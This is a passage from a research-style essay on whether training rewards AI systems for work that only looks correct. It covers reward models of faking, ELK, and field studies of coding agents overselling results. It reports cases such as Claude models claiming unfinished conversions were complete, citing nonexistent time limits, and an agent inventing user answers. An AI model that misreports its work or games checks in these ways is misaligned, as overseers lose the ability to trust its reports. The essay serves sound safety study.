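Several of the faults would have been obvious to anyone. The agents ignored strict limits on paper length and explicit rules about how much time to spend on exploration. Other faults, such as poor judgment about what is worth publishing and clumsy attempts to recover from dead ends, took expertise to see. The original authors could recognize these because they had just worked through the same question, though they may also have preferred their own approach. Few reviewers know a subject that well. The sample is also small,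 with only two papers.

Verifier's law may partly explain both failures, since developers can train more effectively where accurate rewards are easy to obtain. But neither study shows how much open-ended work people cannot judge, because in both, people recognized that the work was bad.

Sources disagree about whether writing is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems as barely trying on tasks that are very hard to check, chiefly conceptual and writing tasks. Bowkis and colleagues put writing among the fuzzy tasks that people judge reliably, and think this is why models already write well. Both could be right about different aspects of writing. A reader can tell at once whether an essay's prose is clear, but may need days of thought to find out whether its argument holds. Redwood Research's complaint also implies that an attentive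 reader can notice the lack of effort, so people can check such tasks to some extent.

None of these studies can measure how much bad work has fooled everyone, because that work received good grades. Researchers can estimate how common it is only if they know more than the judges. Wen and colleagues ensured this by giving raters three minutes for questions whose answers other people had settled without a time limit. Researchers have no such answers for philosophy or long-range forecasts.

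### Alignment research

People disagree most about how hard alignment research is to check. Several AI companies want AI systems to do much of this research, and if people can't judge the results, they may rely on safety methods that don't work. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The examples below are modeled on his essay.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
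|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measurement improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
| Normal science | They run experiments, test predictions and sometimes use mathematics | Finding out whether AI assistance helps people catch another model's errors |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Working out how a future AI system might escape control |

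Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the parts of alignment research that resemble normal science. Physicists and biologists also have to decide whether an experiment was worthwhile and what it means, and they have made clear progress with wide agreement among experts. Companies that want to automate biology or AI development will have to solve the same evaluation problems, so he expects them to spend heavily on solutions that alignment researchers could use too. He is less hopeful where experiments are difficult. He thinks work is harder to evaluate in economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments, and in neuroscience, where they have limited access to the brain.

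He is more worried about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of resolving disagreements about philosophy, politics and the future. They can think about an argument for as long as they like, but they never get to see the right answer. Still, he finds current models decent at philosophy, and he expects automated experiments to improve the methods for judging work that nobody can test directly.

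Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge a colleague's work only by reading it. They usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to do good research and not merely to impress them. They have less evidence that an AI system was trying to do this, so they have to catch more of the faults by checking the work itself. An expert who can evaluate human research well enough may therefore be unable to evaluate equally good research by an AI system.

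Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful because the research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Most of the work behind it may be crisp or resemble normal science, but they argue that the assessment itself depends on two judgments that people make badly.

Developers can't safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on indirect measures, which include honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. They first have to decide what these measures reveal. A researcher can check that a model gave honest answers in 98% of test conversations, but that result may be weak evidence of whether the model would be honest when a lie could give it control of a computer network.

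They then have to combine many pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each suggesting that the next system is not scheming. Suppose the probability of scheming is initially estimated at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely from a system that is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

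Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers provide no evidence and the probability remains 50%. The correct estimate is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

This is about fifty times higher than the first estimate, although none of the ten papers contains a mistake. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would not bring it below 5%. AI systems could make such mistakes more common. Copies of one model may share assumptions that a varied group of human researchers would not, and they can write more papers than anyone can compare.

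Other sciences have such problems too, but later experiments usually expose the errors. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the release of a dangerous system could be what exposes an overconfident assessment.

Leike thinks much of the field has escaped this difficulty. In *Alignment is not solved*, he lists areas in which researchers have made progress measurable. In one of them, weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and researchers calculate how much of the difference between them the stronger model recovers:

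performance gap recovered = (result with weak supervision − weak model's result) / (result with correct supervision − weak model's result).

Suppose a supervisor scores 60% on a task, and a model scores 75% with that supervisor but would score 80% with correct supervision. The model has recovered three-quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%. Measuring this requires tasks with known answers, so the result is again only indirect evidence of whether a method will work where nobody knows the answers.

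Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. He also expects people to be able to follow what a human-level automated researcher does, since alignment research is their own field. *TASTE* casts some doubt on this, because safety researchers who read proposals in their own field agreed on which was better only about half the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. They were predicting the value of future research, though, and judging a finished experiment may be easier.

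Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. But he is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think that even routine work to interpret and combine results can go badly wrong. The disagreement is therefore mainly over how well people can do that work, with or without AI help.

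### A small share of the work

Leike writes that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions based on research taste, such as which experiments are worth running. He suggests that AI systems could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones. Replication would expose a lucky result like the best of Fable 5's repeated runs, but not an error in a theory that all the replications assume.

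A small amount of hard-to-check work can do more damage when other work depends on it. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and people can check 98 of them perfectly. Each of the other two has a 10% chance of containing an error that nobody notices. If the steps are separate, like 100 unrelated letters, an average of 0.2 letters will contain an unnoticed error. If the whole result depends on every step, it will be wrong 19% of the time.

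Research is more like the second case. A team that chooses the wrong question can write excellent code and run flawless experiments without learning anything useful. The hard steps may also be difficult to separate from the rest. A commenter on Leike's essay argues that even a routine programming job contains dozens of fuzzy decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, which are too many to double-check. Leike replied that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much. Both can be true, but people would have to know in advance which decisions matter. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name scheming_test.py. A model that sees this trivial-looking name may realize that researchers are testing it and behave differently.

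Outside research, people often discover that hard-to-check work was flawed when it fails, and a company can then drop a bad strategy. But if developers release a powerful system that hides its aims, they might not get a second attempt.

When there are few such decisions, people can put much more effort into each one than into routine work. Carlsmith hopes that the conceptual work required for a human-level automated researcher is small enough for people to do most of it themselves. A developer could give 25 experts a month to study one safety assessment, though that much effort wouldn't be justified for a monthly set of accounts. This would help a great deal if the experts' mistakes were unrelated, but if all 25 had learned the same wrong theory, they could still approve an unsafe system.

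## Whether training favors errors that checks miss

If a check's mistakes were random, they would do little lasting harm in training, because bad work that passed once would usually fail the next time. But checks often miss the same kinds of error repeatedly, so training might make those errors more common, even while it improves the work in other ways. Two small models, one of deliberate faking and one of ordinary mistakes, show when this would happen.

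### When faking pays

Suppose an AI system earns a reward of 1 if its work passes a check and 0 if it doesn't. The check accepts all good work. If the system attempts the task honestly, it succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, it admits this and earns nothing. It can instead skip the task and hand in something that only looks finished, which passes with probability f. The average reward is s for an honest attempt and f for faking, so faking earns more on average when f is greater than s.

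If the check passes 20% of faked work, it is accurate enough for a task on which 90% of honest attempts succeed, because honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.9 and faked ones 0.2. With the same check, faked attempts earn twice as much as honest ones on a task where only 10% of honest attempts succeed. A developer therefore can't tell whether a check is accurate enough without knowing how hard the task is for the system.

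The system can also try honestly and fake the result only if it fails.

| What the system does | Average reward | Easy task (s = 0.9, f = 0.2) | Hard task (s = 0.1, f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and admits failure | s | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Fakes without trying | f | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tries, and fakes if it fails | s + (1 − s)f | 0.92 | 0.28 |

Unless the check catches every fake, hiding failures earns more reward than admitting them. The difference is 0.02 on the easy task and 0.18 on the hard task.

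Developers can counter this with a penalty. If a caught fake loses p points, faking after a failure earns f − (1 − f)p on average, while admitting the failure still earns 0. With f at 0.2, any penalty above 0.25 makes admitting it the better choice. With f at 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 9, and a penalty that large would also discourage honest attempts if the check sometimes flagged honest errors as fakes. Developers could instead give partial credit for admitting failure, but a system could then earn the credit without trying.

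In the model so far, honest and faked attempts are equally long. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, reports that attempted shortcuts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. This difference matters if training penalizes length. Suppose a full honest attempt loses 0.2 points for its length, and a fake a quarter as long loses 0.05. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time and fakes pass 20% of the time, honesty earns 0.10 on average and faking earns 0.15, even though s is greater than f. But being short isn't enough by itself for a fake to earn a reward. Agents attempted shortcuts on 15 of the benchmark's 20 audited tasks, and none of the shortcuts earned one.

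Training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, so an AI system that occasionally fakes results will do so more often if faking earns more reward than the alternatives, even if the system never calculates which earns more. Training can't strengthen faking if the system never does it during training.

If the model is right, cheating should become more common as tasks get harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on puzzle games with planted opportunities to cheat, each game at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each model played only ten games per level, and the study tested models only after training, so it doesn't show that training caused the pattern. Rogero cites a similar result from another benchmark, where models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start again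 on harder versions.

### What approval leaves behind

Training can favor hidden errors even if the system never fakes anything. Suppose a system writes 100 reports, of which 40 are right, 54 have errors the rater can see, and 6 have errors the rater can't see. The rater approves the 40 right reports and the 6 with hidden errors. If training then makes the system produce only the kinds of report the rater approved, in the same proportions, the share of reports with hidden errors rises from 6% to 13%. The table also shows a harder task, on which the system starts with only 4 right reports.

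| Per 100 reports | Easier task, before training | Easier task, after | Harder task, before | Harder task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 87 | 4 | 40 |
| Visibly wrong | 54 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong in a hidden way | 6 | 13 | 6 | 60 |
| Approved by the rater | 46 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Training more than doubled the number of correct reports the system wrote on the easier task and increased it tenfold on the harder one. But approval no longer reflected the errors that remained. Before training, the rater approved 46 reports on the easier task and 10 on the harder one, which correctly suggested that the system was worse at the harder task. After training, the rater approved every report on both tasks, although 13% were wrong on the easier task and 60% were wrong on the harder one.

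A customer who had always thrown away rejected reports would see no change in the error rate, because 13% of the approved reports were also wrong before training. The customer would just receive more reports, and therefore more hidden errors. A better check on a small sample could still measure the problem. On the easier task, a thorough review of 22 approved reports would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

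Training would keep improving the reports if the rater's mistakes were random. Suppose the rater approves the same number of wrong reports at first, but every wrong report is equally likely to get through. After one round of training, the figures are the same as in the table, but in the next round the rater catches most of the remaining errors. On the harder task, the share of right reports rises from 40% after one round to 91% after two and 99% after three. With hidden errors, it stays at 40% however long the training lasts.

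These calculations assume that the rater never rejects correct work and never improves, and that training only copies approved work. Real training can do better, as in Chandna and colleagues' repaired reading experiment, because practice may teach a skill that also prevents hidden errors. It can do worse if a hidden error is easier to produce than a correct answer.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback will likewise leave mostly the mistakes in AI-generated research that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these could become harder to spot over time. The table doesn't show the second effect, because the rater's blind spot there stays the same. For that effect to occur, the system must produce new kinds of hidden error, which training could then reinforce.

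Christiano has given a reason to expect the worst kinds of missed errors to stay rare for some time. He argued that in most cases, a system learning to tamper with a camera or other sensor would first make clumsier attempts, which a weaker AI system could recognize and which would earn a low reward. He expects this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. It applies mainly to elaborate deception, because an ordinary mistake that nobody notices can earn full reward the first time it occurs.

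Selection can also happen without training, when a program has an agent write several versions of some software and keeps the one that passes the most tests. Zhao and colleagues compared three such procedures, and the results depended on the agent. With the coding agent Codex, the gap between visible and hidden test results was largest when the procedure refined one version repeatedly and kept the best-scoring result. With another agent, OpenCode, that procedure did better than one that explored several branches. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with all three procedures. Choosing by a visible score doesn't always make hidden faults worse, but it didn't remove them in these experiments.

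### Longer tasks and skipped parts

In both models the problem gets worse as tasks get harder, and people tend to give better AI systems more ambitious work. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. It estimated each task's value by comparing it with freelance job postings, and found that the typical task became about 25% more valuable over that period. This is only indirect evidence of a shift towards hard-to-check work, because a more valuable task isn't necessarily longer or harder to check.

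Checks can miss more errors in longer programs because more parts can interact. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs of features that might interfere with each other, and one with 20 features has 190. The number of tests may not grow to match. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines had 54, although the programs in the longer group were about nine times as large. A careful software team might write more tests for a larger program, but to cover every combination of features, the number of tests would have to grow much faster than the program.

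A system can also make its own work harder to check by leaving things out. Suppose a job has one difficult part, which the system gets right 30% of the time. If it tries and fails, the failure is obvious and the rater rejects the whole job. If it leaves that part out without saying so, the rater notices only 20% of the time. With a reward of 1 for an accepted job and 0 for a rejected one, trying earns 0.3 on average and skipping earns 0.8, so training favors the omission.

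Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suspects that something like this happened to Anthropic's models. He found that they tended to skip the harder parts of large jobs, particularly parts that a program couldn't easily check. He tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded them for skipping parts that might clearly fail and for not mentioning the omission. He also noticed that they tended to run narrow tests that were almost certain to pass rather than test a finished program as a whole, perhaps because failed tests had coincided with low rewards in training.

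### Christiano's forecast and its critics

In 2019, Christiano forecast more broadly that society's growing reliance on machine learning would favor goals that people can measure easily over short periods. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder to improve by trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen the difference by trying far more strategies than people can.

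People would then rely on measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as a company's profit for its value to customers. When a stand-in led to bad results, they would improve it or add restrictions. Christiano thought this would work for a while, until the system became too complicated for people to correct by reasoning about it. There might be no clear moment when everybody agreed that something had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a time. He was describing how he thought a failure would most likely happen, but he thought it more likely than not that people would avoid catastrophe.

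One critic answered with a story about George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented a practical method for solving a large class of planning problems in the late 1940s. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and asked his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. The critic concluded that people try a new method on many problems, quickly notice where it fails and stop using it there.

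The 500 gallons of vinegar were an obvious error, however. A diet that tasted good but slowly damaged Dantzig's health would have tested the forecast better. In the discussion that followed, another writer pointed out that early algorithms only made recommendations, which people could ignore, while newer systems may act before anybody realizes what they are doing.

The critic also saw no evidence that the forecast had come true by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already widely used. Defenders replied that AI still played a very small part in the economy. One defender cited social media feeds that pursue clicks by changing what users want, though the extent of this effect was disputed. The GPT-4o update is a clearer example of a system that learned to please people in the short term, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, which is closer to what the critic would have predicted.

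Another objection was that machine learning's success at a task depends on more than measurability. A country's economic output, for instance, is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures to learn from. A defender answered that deep learning would probably overcome its other weaknesses, and that doing what people mean instead of what they measure was the ability most likely to lag.

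Other commenters observed that companies and governments already pursue what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals. Christiano agreed that advanced AI wouldn't necessarily have the problem. He expected it because machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, which requires a way to measure what works.

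The narrower part of the forecast has held up well, since AI systems have improved fastest on tasks that are easy to check accurately. The larger claim, that people would gradually lose the ability to correct the results, is much harder to test because it concerns a time when AI systems run most of the economy, and Christiano expected the early stages to look like ordinary prosperity.

### Greenblatt's experience

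Some of the most detailed evidence on current systems is one expert's account of using them. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote on Redwood Research's blog that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, or stopped early and reported that they had finished. He had used them mostly on large or difficult projects, and he saw these faults mainly on larger and harder tasks, on tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and on tasks that a program couldn't easily check. He thought AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself.

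In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model said it had deliberately kept the old versions so that the program would stay compatible with earlier code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

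He then tried to prevent early stopping by requiring the model, before finishing, to write a sentence confirming that it had completed the whole task and a checklist. The model sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. When another AI system pointed out missing work, the model sometimes cited time limits that didn't exist as the reason.

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. He suspects the models were following a collection of habits that had earned rewards, and doubts that they were consciously pursuing a plan to deceive him. This explanation fits both models. A model is less likely to succeed honestly on a large, vague task, and a false claim of success is more likely to pass.

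His account can't establish the cause, though, because he had no access to the training data and did not compare the same model with and without the suspected rewards. He also used the models in unusual ways, often near the limit of their abilities, and expects fewer problems in ordinary programming where a person works closely with the model. Some of the faults may reflect the models' lack of skill. Others may stem from the cap on how much text a model can handle, since Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching it. Opus 4.6, which could handle five times as much text, had less trouble with this. Both models are now several generations old.

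Greenblatt put the probability that these faults would be greatly reduced within a year (by April 2027), or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI systems, at about 70%. He gave about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Both figures refer to tasks that are as demanding for future systems as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought it very likely that similar faults would persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and tests are little use.

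### Overselling in real coding sessions

Greenblatt's post led researchers to look for the same behavior in other people's work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from August 2026, covers 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share, and the rest from Transluce's own staff.

The researchers defined overselling as giving the user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence in the record supports, when the agent could easily have given an accurate one. Claude Opus 5 judged each session by detailed rules and called a case severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether it should stand.

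| Behavior | Public sessions | Severe cases, public | Transluce's sessions | Severe cases, Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Weakening a review or monitoring process without permission | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In a severe case, an agent was supposed to ask a user about the design of some software. Its tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. The agent invented the answers and saved them as the user's decisions for other agents to follow. In a mild case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it could not log in to see the page. It had good reason to think the link was there, and the user could check at a glance.

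A single claim like the one about the menu link was enough for a session to count toward the 34.7%, and an overstatement counted even if the agent corrected it later. So the figure doesn't mean that a third of the sessions went badly wrong. But Transluce found it hard to catch lies of omission, because a judge has to notice that something is missing from a long record. The study is therefore weakest on the kind of error that training would favor if the two models are right.

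Transluce did not measure whether overselling was more common on hard-to-check tasks, so its results don't test Greenblatt's main claim. They show that overselling occurs well beyond his own projects. The rates for individual AI models range from 17% to 62%, but they don't show which model is more honest, because people used the models for different tasks and some samples are very small.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tracked such faults over time in 20,574 sessions. They counted a fault only when the developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 faults, and in about 23% of them the agent had misreported its own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of faults per developer message fell. But the shares of faults that involved false reports and violated instructions both rose, while the share that involved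 faulty code fell.

This is roughly what the selection model predicts, since training should remove the errors that tests catch before the ones they miss. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that rewards may favor working code and signs of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. But false reports can become less common even as they make up a larger share of faults. If faults fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages while the share involving false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand messages.

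The evidence for the rising share of false reports is also fairly weak. The trend was statistically significant overall, but not when agents in code editors and agents run from the command line were analyzed separately. The two studies overlap, because Tang and colleagues included sessions from SWE-chat. They also counted only faults that developers complained about, so their data can't include errors that nobody noticed.

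### Faults that customers notice

AI companies have a strong incentive to fix faults that annoy their customers. A programmer who keeps finding unfinished work that a model reported as finished may switch to a competitor. The overall decline that Tang and colleagues measured is consistent with this incentive, although the models also became more capable over the same period.

Customers can be a better check than the rater because they live with the results, so training on the errors they discover can undo part of the damage from training on raters' approval. Suppose customers eventually discover four of the six hidden errors in the earlier example, and the developer trains the system not to repeat them. The share of approved reports that are wrong then falls from 13% to 5% on the easier task and from 60% to 33% on the harder one.

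Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to help considerably but not to solve the problem. Companies might collect better grades only for tasks that are profitable and fairly easy to check. This would make their products more useful but wouldn't do much for research that is hard to judge. They might instead find training methods that make a system work honestly on all kinds of tasks. He thinks the problem could then mostly disappear, provided the systems weren't already scheming against their developers.

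The pressure is weaker when the harm appears late or falls on somebody else. If an AI system keeps a small business's accounts and they balance every month, the owner has no reason to complain, at least until a tax inspector asks for the receipts.

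## Whether conduct on checked tasks carries over to unchecked ones

A developer usually trains one model on tasks that somebody can check and then sells it for all kinds of work. The same system may keep accounts for a firm whose accountant reviews them carefully and for owners who never check them. Even if every check in training were accurate, the claim that rewarding appearances is harmless would still depend on what the system does for those owners.

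An outcome-seeking system aims at the result the rater wants, while an approval-seeking system aims at whatever the rater will accept. These terms describe patterns of behavior and don't imply anything like a human motive. If the rater is always right, both patterns receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. Their rewards differ only when the rater is wrong, and then the approval-seeking system receives more.

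### One wrong label in a hundred

Suppose a developer trains a model to judge whether programs work. The training set has 10,000 programs, which engineers have labeled "works" or "broken", and the model earns a point whenever its answer matches the label. The engineers are right 99% of the time. Their mistakes are all of one kind, because they never notice when a program fails only in leap years. A perfectly skilled model would earn these points:

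| | 9,900 programs with correct labels | 100 programs with leap-year faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-seeking model | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Approval-seeking model | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

A difference of 1% can have a large effect late in training. Training with automatic checks usually reinforces only the attempts that score above the average for the same problem, so once the model gets the 9,900 ordinary programs right every time, training on them changes nothing. If its answers about the other 100 programs still vary, only those programs continue to change the model, and they move it toward the wrong answers.

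This happens only if the model can predict the mistakes. If the engineers had mislabeled 100 programs at random, a model that hadn't memorized the labels could do no better than give the true answer every time, and both models would earn about 9,900 points. But the mistakes don't have to be perfectly predictable. Suppose 120 programs fail only in leap years, and the engineers miss 100 of these faults and catch 20. A model that calls all 120 programs sound earns 9,980 points, while one that always gives the true answer earns 9,900.

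The developer then uses the model to review 1,000 programs that nobody will check. These are harder, and the engineers would have misjudged 300 of them. The outcome-seeking model gets all 1,000 right and the approval-seeking model gets 700 right, even though it scored better in training.

Correcting the 100 bad labels would remove the approval-seeking model's advantage and penalize a model that had learned to predict what an ordinary engineer thinks. But a model could instead learn to predict the verdict of the more careful process that produced the new labels. That model would score the same as the outcome-seeking model until it encountered a fault that this process also misses.

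### A theft that the camera missed

Christiano, Cotra and Xu analyzed the same problem in their 2021 report, using the example of the AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. To do this correctly, it sometimes has to represent facts that the camera doesn't show. For example, if a thief is going to put a screen displaying the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor must account for the screen to get the picture right.

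Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still there. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so they would train the reporter on those and hope it also answers honestly in situations they don't understand.

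"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's internal model of events and puts them into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
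|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People watching the video can correctly label the untouched diamond and the open theft, but not the hidden theft. Both reporters get full marks on the first two cases. The reporters score equally well if people never make a mistake in the training data, but even one mistake gives the human simulator a higher score because it copies the mistake.

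Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable one, and they call a system an evaluation simulator if it gives the answers its evaluator would believe. The first theorem shows that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, as the engineers did with leap years, every system that earns the most reward possible in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. The second shows that if evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one maximum-reward system over another may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

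The theorem about learnable mistakes gives a definite result, but it applies only to systems that earn every available point. It doesn't cover a model that earned 9,900 out of 10,000, and real training usually stops short of the maximum. The theorem about perfect feedback shows that a bad result is possible but not how likely it is. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that score equally well, but real methods do, because they learn some patterns more easily than others.

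### Whether honest answers are easier to learn

Good conduct on checked tasks may carry over to unchecked ones because training may find an outcome-seeking system before an approval-seeking one. On a task with exact checks, both systems have to work out the right answer, but the approval-seeking one also has to keep track of what the rater will accept. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor it reads from has already worked out what is going on, and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

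They also describe how this could fail. The direct translator is simpler at first, because it only needs a way to find a few human concepts in the predictor, while a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world. But a very advanced predictor might represent the vault as a vast number of atoms, and the translator would then need a complicated rule to find the diamond among them. The simulator would stay the same size, because people's reasoning doesn't get more complicated when the predictor does. Beyond some point, a preference for simplicity would favor the simulator.

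Training could instead favor reporters that do little computing, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, whereas a human simulator has to reason through the whole scene as a person would. Developers could also favor reporters that stop early in the predictor's calculation, since the theft comes before any clue that a person might notice. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera shows a false picture, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it, so a reporter that stops there is fast but gives the wrong answer.

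The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, then asked the public for ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea was to penalize reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might raise the fake picture a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator would report every theft. A human simulator would report the slower ones and then suddenly report that the diamond is safe, so it would be penalized. The center objected that a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes, so a direct translator's answers might jump too.

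These objections carry less weight as forecasts than as warnings. The center wanted a method that works however the AI system reasons internally, so it rejected an idea once anyone could imagine a plausible system that would defeat it. That standard makes sense for a guarantee, but an idea's failure to meet it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues were careful not to claim that it would.

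A model's general knowledge also affects which habit is simpler. A model trained on much of the internet has already learned a lot about what people find convincing, so keeping track of the rater may add little complexity. In an online discussion about whether AI is easy to control, one researcher compared two aims a chatbot might learn: making users happy and getting them to press the thumbs-up button. As long as the two always coincide, he saw no reason to expect training to favor the first, because both are simple ideas for a model that has learned about the button. He added that a model can't aim for the button until it has learned that the button exists, so the problem might appear only in more capable models, and perhaps suddenly.

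### Relying on transfer

Some researchers expect training on checkable tasks to improve AI systems' work on tasks that are hard to check. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, defended such a plan in a 2025 exchange with a critic. Developers would give AI systems most of their skills by training them on tasks with reliable automatic checks, and then fine-tune them for hard-to-verify tasks, much as they now apply RLHF to chatbots.

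The critic thought this only moved the problem to the final step, where people rate the arguments. If they can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, their ratings will reward the ones they already like. He recalled an imagined essay contest on what a funder of AI safety work is getting wrong. The funder's judges give the prize to whoever assures them that the danger is even smaller than they thought, and a system trained on such judgments would learn to reassure them too.

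Clymer agreed that training systems to repeat people's current opinions would be far worse than giving people more time to think. He wanted to train them to imitate how people improve their opinions. A developer would look at how a system changes its mind when it gets new evidence, and would trust it with long research projects if it did this as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. This avoids asking raters to judge conclusions they can't evaluate. But the developer still sees only how the system appears to change its mind, and an approval-seeking system would learn to look reasonable whenever somebody was watching. Clymer's plan requires, but doesn't supply, separate evidence that the system isn't seriously faking its good behavior.

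Bowkis and colleagues cite the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, for the suggestion that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to other kinds of work, including work that people judge badly. In the interview, Amodei was less certain about tasks without objective checks, such as planning a mission or writing a novel, than about programming and mathematics.

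Bowkis and colleagues answer that nobody can measure this kind of transfer directly without a way to judge work on the unchecked task. Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They can't grade the designs reliably, so they train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two skills look related, and learning to predict the results might require understanding why models lie. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the model will have learned to predict the results of bad tests, and its training scores will look just as good as if the tests were sound.

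Conduct on unchecked tasks cannot be measured directly, but researchers can gather indirect evidence about it. They can withhold known answers during training, then use them to test what the model learned. Weak-to-strong experiments, which began in 2023, work this way, with a weaker model in place of the fallible human rater.

The performance gap recovered, the measure Leike describes, can be read as a test of the two aims. In the earlier example, a strong model that perfectly copied its weak supervisor's verdicts would score 60%, as the supervisor did, and recover none of the gap. A model that ignored the supervisor's mistakes would score 80% and recover all of it. A score of 75% therefore means the model did not copy most of the mistakes it could have avoided.

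Such a result is encouraging, but a strong model might fail to copy its supervisor's mistakes only because it can't predict them. A small model's mistakes may look haphazard, whereas people's mistakes are more regular and common in the text models train on, so a model may find a human rater much easier to copy. The 2023 experiments also used models that are now old. By 2026, according to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents were doing research to improve the gap recovered. This makes the measure more useful, but it also makes any flaw in it matter more.

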